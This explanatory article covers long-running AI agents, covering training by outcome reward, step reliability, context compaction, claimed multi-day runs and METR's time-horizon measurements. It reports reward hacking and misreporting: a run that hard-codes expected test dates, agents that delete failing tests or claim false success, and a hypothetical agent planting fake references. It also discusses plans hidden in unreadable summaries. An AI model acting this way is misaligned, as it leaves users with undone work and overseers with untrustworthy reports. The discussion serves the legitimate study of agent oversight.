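| A | 40 | Found the fault and repaired it | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 120 | Damaged another file, noticed 60 steps later, undid the damage and repaired the fault | 1 | +0.58 |
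| C | 25 | Made the program return the exact dates that the tests look for | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 200 | Diagnosed the fault correctly, but made a typing error in the last edit | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the blunder in run B and the cheating in run C more likely, and the sound diagnosis in run D less likely. Over thousands of tasks, much of this averages out. Agents that rerun the tests after each edit succeed more often than agents that don't, so training reinforces that habit overall, while a harmless detour is reinforced in some runs and discouraged in others. But training will keep reinforcing the cheating in run C if it keeps passing the tests.

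Learning this way is slow because a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about a run that may contain tens of thousands of tokens. Nakano and colleagues had tried it with WebGPT in 2021. A second model, trained on people's preferences, scored the finished answer, and a small penalty on each token kept WebGPT close to its earlier behaviour. How WebGPT answered explained slightly more of the variation in scores than how it browsed, even though browsing took many more steps. The researchers therefore had it answer another 15 times after each run, using the quotations from that run, which roughly doubled what it learned from a given amount of data.

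Even so, the gain was modest. Judges preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers 58% of the time over those of a model that only imitated people. When the imitating model wrote 64 answers and the scoring model picked one, judges preferred that answer to the imitating model's usual single answer 68% of the time. The researchers left reinforcement learning out of the versions they evaluated. It was more useful later, on stronger models. OpenAI reports that during o3's development, performance kept improving as the company put more computing power into this kind of training.

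### From 99% to 99.9%

A long run needs very reliable steps. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the run, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* gives the length it can manage:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | Length at which half the runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
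| 99% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 5% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 6,931 steps |

The agent in the second row can work ten times as long as the agent in the first, but it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

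The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't correct them. These assumptions aren't very realistic. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 99.9%, so learning to check its work can help as much as making fewer mistakes.

Mistakes also cluster by task. Suppose an agent gets 99.99% of steps right on half its tasks and 98% on the other half, perhaps because it misunderstands what those tasks require. The average is still about 99%. But the agent completes 97% of the 300-step tasks in the first half and almost none in the second, or 49% overall. An estimate based only on the average would be 5%, about a tenth of the actual rate.

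### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant within a run. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

If "table" is 40, "river" is −15 and "chair" is 7, the correct running totals are 40, 25 and 32. A model that answers 40, 26 and 33 has failed the task, but only its second turn counts as wrong, because in the third turn it correctly added 7 to 26. This scoring keeps one early mistake from making all the later turns count as wrong.

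The researchers gave this task to open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, that would imply about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Looking up numbers and adding them were each easy on their own, so the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

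Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, either because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the worse the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue text in the same way it began, so wrong sums in the text make another wrong sum more likely.

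Models trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to match the earlier text, but the setup also removed their reasoning from previous turns, and the reasoning they did write never referred back to earlier answers.

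For models without reasoning, deleting all but the most recent turns also helped. WebGPT started fresh at every step, which would have limited the damage similarly. But deleting earlier turns works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. An agent that loses the record of why it changed a file may well change it back.

Leading agents now reason as they work, so the addition task provides little evidence that self-conditioning limits them. Realistic tasks provide some evidence that it does. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although they admit that such judgements are subjective. An old mistake can also harm an agent's later work without the agent imitating it. If the agent damages a file at step 30, the file is still damaged at step 90, however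 carefully the model reasons.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single response. When they received many words at once and had to return only the final sum, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. These additions take place within a reasoning trace and are far simpler than tool steps. The researchers call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

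### One score for the whole run

When training rewards the end state, a search at step 12 can get its credit from tests that run after step 300, and the model learns whatever makes those tests pass. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened this behaviour if the model had stumbled on it. They considered the actual risk very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, but agents that run their own programs can do far more.

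The incentive to set things up for later is limited, though. In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends on nothing after the run ends, so the model has no direct reason to care about the following week. A developer can also subtract points for forbidden actions during the run. But within a run of several hundred steps, the model still has a strong incentive to take early steps only for what they make possible later, and the short-call premise was meant to rule out that incentive.

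Tool steps also aren't stateless, because the scaffold automatically passes the whole record, often including the reasoning, from one step to the next. Anthropic requires developers to send the model's last block of reasoning back complete and unmodified during tool use, so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's interface can preserve o3's reasoning between tool steps while showing developers only a summary. A plan may therefore persist in notes that the person using the model can't read, unlike the notes Ought allowed.

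Tool steps leave a record of what the model did. Nakano and colleagues counted this as an advantage over plain GPT-3, since people could inspect the entire browsing process. The scaffold usually keeps the record, so the model can't leave out a search the way it can leave a hint out of its reasoning trace. OpenAI relied on such records when it tested o3 with web access. A second model checked every attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give away the answer, and OpenAI marked as wrong any attempt that the second model flagged.

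That reviewer knew what to look for. The edit in run C of the four-run example is also visible, but a reviewer has to realise that the dates come from the tests. At 500 tokens per step, the record of a 300-step call takes about seven and a half hours to read, and it can contain a plan whose individual commands all look reasonable.

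## How can a run last for hours or days?

An agent that uses 500 tokens per tool step fills a million-token window after about 2,000 steps. Some runs last for days, so the agent has to keep track of its work somewhere else, such as in a summary, a file or another agent's window.

### What a compaction keeps

The most direct method is compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. At first, scaffolds did this with models that had not been trained to use such summaries. Vaughan writes in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2026) that this caused coherence failures on very long tasks. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presents that model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows. When a session nears the window's limit, Codex compacts it and the model continues in a fresh window, as many times as the task requires. According to Vaughan, the summary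 includes variable names, design decisions, unsolved bugs and pending steps.

Suppose an agent has to change a booking program so that it stores times in UTC, the international standard, instead of local time. The agent has a 200,000-token window, its instructions take 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 500. The scaffold compacts the context at 180,000 tokens, which the agent reaches after 340 steps. It keeps the instructions and replaces the other 170,000 tokens with a 3,000-token summary. The details in the table are illustrative.

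| Before compaction | In the summary | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| The text of 60 files | The names of 14 changed files and 5 still to do | The text, which it can read again |
| The output of 45 test runs | "Two tests fail, both in calendar export" | The older error messages |
| A long look at why the export code rounds times to the minute | "Don't change the rounding" | The evidence for this rule |
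| A failed attempt at step 210 to convert times inside the database, which garbled bookings made when the clocks changed | Nothing | The knowledge that this approach fails |

Losing the text of the files does little harm because they are still on the disk. Losing the record of the earlier attempt does more harm, because the agent may try the same conversion again at step 420. If no test covers clock changes, it may keep the result this time.

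A run of 3,000 steps would go through eight compactions. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail has a 66% chance of surviving all eight. But compaction also makes long runs much cheaper. Over those 3,000 steps, the model would read about 290 million tokens in total, compared with about 2.3 billion without compaction. The last request without compaction would also need a window of 1.5 million tokens.

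### Files, task lists and helpers

A milder method is to clear old tool results. When the context passes a set size, the scaffold deletes the oldest file contents and test output but keeps the model's own text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* announced such a feature, called "context editing", in September 2025. Clearing tool results often frees a lot of space, since they tend to be the largest part of the context. But it also changes an early part of the prompt, so the server can't reuse its cached computation for anything after the first deletion.

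At the same time, Anthropic released a memory tool that lets a model write files outside its context window and read them later. A fact saved in a file doesn't have to be carried through repeated summaries, but it helps only if the model opens the file when it needs the fact. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a simpler aid, a to-do list that Codex uses to track its progress.

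The version control software that programmers use, usually Git, also works as a memory for agents. It stores every saved change, or commit, with a short message. An agent starting with an empty context window can read what changed and why, and can undo changes.

Alibaba's Qwen team kept the task list on the website GitHub when its model Qwen3.8-Max built a command-line program called oh-my-cli, according to Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), which reproduces the team's post in translation. Each new requirement became an issue, an entry in that list. The agent claimed an issue, wrote the code and ran the tests. If the tests passed, the change went into the program, and if something went wrong, the issue went back for repair. The agent therefore didn't need its earlier work in context to find its next job.

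Finally, an agent can give part of the work to helpers with their own context windows. If a helper reads 150,000 tokens of code and returns a 500-token report, the parent's window grows by only 500 tokens. But helpers working on the same project need a common record. Anthropic had Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In several early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

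The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform by the Columbia University group DAPLab and colleagues (2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of mathematical statements that links each statement to the ones its proof relies on. An agent can pick an open statement and prove it from those statements without reading their proofs. Those proofs may not exist yet, since another agent can work on them at the same time.

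### The longest claimed runs

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the longest runs that developers reported grew from hours to more than two weeks. The table lists these claims as the developers announced them. Its sources include Alibaba (2026) for Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* for the proof.

| Published | System | Claimed duration | Agents | Did people step in? | Outside check of the result | Source |
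|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | More than 7 hours | Apparently one | No, according to OpenAI | None known | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Apparently one | Very little | None known | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Apparently one | No, according to OpenAI | None known | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 16 days | Number not given | No, according to Alibaba | None known, but the code is public | Alibaba |
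| September 2026 | A Claude research model (Fermat) | 11 days | Dozens | Occasional hints on priorities | Yes, by a mathematician and two outside programs | Anthropic |

The three claims from 2025 are hard to assess. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an entire application in 30 hours, whereas the earlier Opus 4 had worked autonomously for only seven. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* reports that the application had about 11,000 lines of code. But *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* (Edwards, 2025) points out that Anthropic gave no specific details of the tasks. The Decoder noted the same about OpenAI's 24-hour tasks. Neither company published how many attempts of this length failed, so the figures show the best results the developers observed, which may be far from what a user can expect.

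By 30 July 2026, the oh-my-cli project had 265 commits, or about 17 a day over 16 days, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. The agent took its tasks partly from users' feedback, so people influenced the work even if nobody wrote code or corrected it. The agent may also have spent much of that time waiting, as the one in the Horizon experiment did.

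In another Qwen run, the model received a research paper about choosing training data and had to reproduce its results, then improve on them. It worked for about 125 hours and performed just over 1,100 operations, an average of one every seven minutes. It probably spent much of that time waiting for its 33 rounds of training other models to finish. The team says the model confirmed the paper's six main conclusions in the first 37 hours and then tested 18 ideas of its own, one of which beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test.

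### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The Fermat run has by far the best evidence. Agents worked in parallel from 7 to 17 August and wrote about six billion tokens, which one person would need some 300,000 hours to read. People contributed the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice, such as to finish a certain part soon. The agents also built on existing work, including Lean's main library of proofs and 106 files adapted from two human projects.

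Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. These checks caught several false statements early, but the reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, which another agent then refuted by computing a case that the first had only reasoned through.

The team checked the final proof without depending on these reviews. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the statements it relies on, so the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project. It then ran two outside programs. One confirmed that the proof establishes the intended statement with no extra assumptions. The other, a separately written checker called nanoda, accepted every part. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the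 proof and praised it. The project put a known argument into a form that a computer can check, and Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the same theorem. This shows why a second checker is worth having. It doesn't reveal an error in Anthropic's proof, and an error is less likely because nanoda also accepted that proof.

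### How 50 workflows rewrote Bun

A project can also take days without any single agent working that long. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, the program Claude Code uses to run JavaScript, used Claude to rewrite it from Zig into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun had. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of code. The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each a loop in which Claude agents wrote code, reviewed it and applied the corrections.

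Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into PORTING.md. A workflow then examined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in LIFETIMES.tsv. All later agents worked from these two files.

In a trial run on three source files, one agent translated each file, two reviewed the translation, and a fourth made the corrections. Sumner then started the same loop on all 1,448 files. Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with each other's work because they shared one copy of the project. One used a Git command that sets unsaved changes aside, another restored such changes, and a third discarded everything unsaved. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands, then divided the work among four copies of the project with 16 agents each.

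The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents had translated every file after about two days, but nothing compiled. They took about another 12 hours to fix around 1,600 compiler errors. Further workflows got the main commands working and then went through the tests. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the loop that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

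The average source file had about 370 lines. At four agents per file, the translation alone would have involved nearly 5,800 calls, most of them presumably short. If Sumner gave an instruction and got control back hours later, the whole workflow was also one long call by the definition used here, with thousands of smaller ones inside it. But no agent needed to fit the whole project in its context window, or even to see a summary of everything the others had done.

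### Most calls take less than a minute

These records are much longer than typical runs. The median turn in Anthropic's data on Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and a 30-hour run is 40 times as long as even the 45-minute turns at the long end of that data. Below the 99th percentile, turn lengths barely changed over the months of the study, though an influx of inexperienced users may have hidden some growth.

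The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. According to The Decoder's report on the study, one would expect jumps if better models were the only cause. Anthropic infers that existing models could already work for longer than people let them. Either users' growing trust or more ambitious tasks would explain the steady growth.

The study also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt when it goes wrong, which is rarely necessary for someone who approves every action first. Interrupting works only while the person is watching, which is hard to keep up for 30 hours.

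### Do long runs hide their faults?

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks most claims of long autonomous runs are mistaken. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026), he calls the problem "silent failing", in which an agent gets something wrong, reports success and builds the next part on the error. It may also delete a failing test, or write the test's expected value directly into the program. He says there is no corroborated evidence of anyone getting reliable work from agents over long periods without human intervention.

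Gorman's main evidence comes from mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and runs the tests again. A fault might be changing "less than" to "at most". If the tests still pass, they would probably miss a real fault of that kind. Gorman says this usually shows a high probability that the code is broken without its owners knowing. But the method measures how good the tests are, and a program with weak tests may still work. His essay gives no figures.

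He also cites a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long experiments at Cursor and Anthropic, and says that neither worked. That is too harsh on the compiler. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it could build the Linux kernel, though it still relied on an existing compiler for one part and had other gaps.

The Bun port fared better, probably because its tests were better. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be used to check both the Zig and the Rust versions, and the agents didn't have to invent a standard for their own work. Reviewing agents also found faults that the compiler had missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

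Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the port. Users would have noticed serious faults if they were common, but rare ones could remain.

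A correct result can still have serious defects. In the Fermat proof, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and most of those needed individual repair. These figures come from Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published. The checkers don't detect these problems because they test only whether the proof is valid.

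Gorman is talking about runs without intervention, and people guided both Bun and Fermat, so the two projects don't refute him. They do suggest that long runs can be trusted when the agents work towards an existing standard that they didn't write, as they did in both projects. The same model wrote oh-my-cli and ran the loop that tested it, so Gorman's objection applies much more strongly there.

### Plans that outlast the window

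Ought allowed notes between stateless calls because a supervisor could read them. In a long run, the model largely decides what to write down, and with a memory tool it also decides when to reread it. After the compaction in the booking example, the agent relies on 3,000 tokens of its own writing to guide its next 330 or so steps. It still has its plan, but most of the text that led to the plan is gone.

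The Fermat run contains a harmless example of earlier work shaping later work. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that others had expected to take weeks. Nobody had planned to reuse a proof it had written the previous Friday, but the agent explained that this proof already contained the hard part.

A supervisor could read the eight summaries of a 3,000-step run in a little over an hour, compared with about 75 hours for the full record. But the model can leave important things out of a summary, such as a test it cheated on. Some summaries are also partly unreadable. In Bolin's account of Codex, the compacted record includes an encrypted item that users can't inspect. And if developers reward the model for how the whole run turns out, training favours summaries that help the model finish the task, whether or not a person could learn much from them.

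Developers can still limit what reaches a call. Sumner gave his reviewing agents only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. He did this to find more bugs, but it also meant that an author could pass them a plan only through the code. The translating agents, by contrast, all worked from two files that Claude had written. Sumner read both, but a mistake or hidden aim that he missed could have affected all 1,448 translations, even if each agent's context window was small.

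## What do METR's time horizons measure, and how fast have they grown?

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. The 12 hours are how long a skilled person would need for the task, though people often take them to be how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A horizon therefore can't be compared with the 30-hour runs that developers advertise, which are measured in clock time.

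### How METR finds the horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Thomas Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks. These professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could.

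A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the ordinary average would be five).

An agent then attempts every task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success *P* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ)

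This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *H*. β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, (*t*/*H*)ᵝ equals one quarter, so *t* = *H*/4^(1/β).

Opus 4.6 is predicted to succeed on 50% of tasks about 12 hours long and 80% of tasks about 70 minutes long, which makes β roughly 0.6. The table applies that curve to four tasks from METR's paper and to a working week. The percentages are predictions for tasks of each length in general, so the model's results on these tasks may differ.

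| Task | Time for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | 99.7% |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 93% |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes | 82% |
| Make a financial testing program much faster by moving its work to a graphics chip | 8 hours | 56% |
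| Any task of one working week | 40 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, so a task has to be ten times as long for the model's success rate to fall from 80% to 50%, and the model should still succeed one time in three on tasks as long as a working week. For the same reason, high reliability requires much shorter tasks. The curve puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but it shouldn't be taken literally that far out. One of the paper's main authors estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, whereas the whole suite had 170 tasks.

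### From two seconds to a working week

METR has since revised its figures several times. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14 and a half hours to about 12 and raised its 80% horizon from 63 minutes to 70. Both changes would be expected if the mistake had made the curve too flat.

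The latest revision is from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported on public models' abilities in AI research. The new suite has more open-ended tasks than the original, and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

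The table lists the versions separately. Most figures in the corrected column are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Released | Model | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected | November 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – | – | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | – | – | – |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | – | – | – |
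| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | – |
| December 2024 | o1 | – | – | 40 minutes | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | – | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 3 hours | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | – | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | – |
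| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | about 16 hours or more | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | about a working week |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew more than 20,000-fold in seven years. How fast it is growing now depends on where one starts counting and on which suite one uses. METR gives these doubling times:

| Models released since | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
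|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two values for the whole period agree partly because both use the same old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Among later models, the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend for these models steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks.

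According to Faisal, the doubling time in the November update is about 3.6 months, or ten-fold growth a year, compared with less than four-fold at the seven-month rate in the 2025 paper. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the original plot's finding as four months, but METR originally found seven. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post written after the January release, also estimated ten-fold growth. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets, but the November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

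Small differences in the doubling time change forecasts a lot. The 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra was at 40 hours in September 2026 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model should reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027. The METR note warns against reading much into such extrapolations, because most months-long projects also require people to work together, and METR's tasks up to then were all self-contained.

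### How precise are the figures?

METR gives each estimate with a 95% confidence interval. It draws random samples from its own tasks and results, refits the curve to each one, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author has "no idea" whether the true figure is three and a half hours or six and a half.

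The intervals got wider because the suite had too few tasks that the models couldn't do. To estimate where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. The 2025 suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the January suite had 31. The extra tasks lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a few weeks later Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

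METR could tell from its tasks only that Claude Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted them. When it added the model in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media, where some people took the result as a sign of take-off.

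The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and uses estimates for the rest. Human timing is one of Nathan Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph*. He accuses METR of relying on a tiny and biased sample of its peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers.

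That objection applies more to individual horizons than to the trend. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors barely change the slope over the whole period. An error confined to the longest tasks can distort the recent trend, as Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out. If the estimates for those tasks are too high, the newest models look better than they are, and part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 isn't real.

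The scaffold also matters a little. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes under METR's old evaluation software and 78 under the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Of the five models compared, only o3 and GPT-4o had statistically significant differences in their scores, and both did better under the old software. With this much noise, a new model's 10% or 20% lead over the last one means little. METR's data are much stronger evidence that models of 2026 can do far longer tasks than models of 2024.

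### What if the model cheats?

An agent can pass automatic tests by cheating, as in the earlier example of the program that miscalculates dates. METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in the runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. In January, METR also revised or dropped some tasks because they were too easy to cheat on.

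Finding the cheating doesn't settle how to score it. Suppose a model attempts 12-hour tasks 100 times and passes 50 times, and reviewers find that it cheated in 10 of the 50. If the slope of the curve stays at 0.6, the model's horizon depends on what METR does with those ten runs:

| Treatment of the ten runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 50 of 100 | 12 hours |
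| Leave them out | 40 of 90 | about 8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 | about 6 hours |

Rescoring one success in five as a failure halves the horizon because the curve is so shallow that a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way.

Someone who wants to delegate work to a model should count cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done. Someone worried about what a model could do should be more careful about counting it that way, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting the runs as successes is hard to defend as a measure of software skill, though getting around a scorer is also an ability.

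### Does an agent's risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results might have a very simple explanation. Perhaps an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is the formula for step-by-step reliability again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon *H* would then succeed at a task of length *t* with probability

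*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Setting this to 80% gives *t* = 0.32 *H*. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, which is easy to test. The 80% figures for the earlier models come from *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread (tdo, 2025). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

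| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's model | 80% horizon by METR's fit | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

Ord's model is somewhat off for o3 and far off for the two newer Claude models. Its predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is more than three times too long.

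The test has a weakness, though, because METR derives both the 50% and 80% horizons from one two-parameter curve fitted to all of a model's results. If a model starts to solve more of the longest tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. That may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice GPT-5's while their 80% horizons hardly differed.

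METR's description of GPT-5's results is a better test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk, its chance of success on these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. In six attempts at each task, it would then get all six right or all six wrong on at most about 7% of the tasks, but METR found such uniform results on about two thirds.

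So tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. This rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but Ord could still be right that each task has a constant risk of failure per minute. That risk may be high for some tasks and low for others. The average success rate over such a mixture falls quickly at first, as the risky tasks fail, and then slowly, which is the flat curve that METR finds.

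A task's length is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent can complete it. Users could confidently delegate the 12-hour tasks that agents complete reliably, but METR's curve doesn't show which ones those are.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's earlier suites contain only tasks that a program can score, and developers train models by reinforcement learning on this kind of task. METR acknowledges in its note that this makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, since the test would have to be more realistic than the developers' training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that the measures of AI progress that sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

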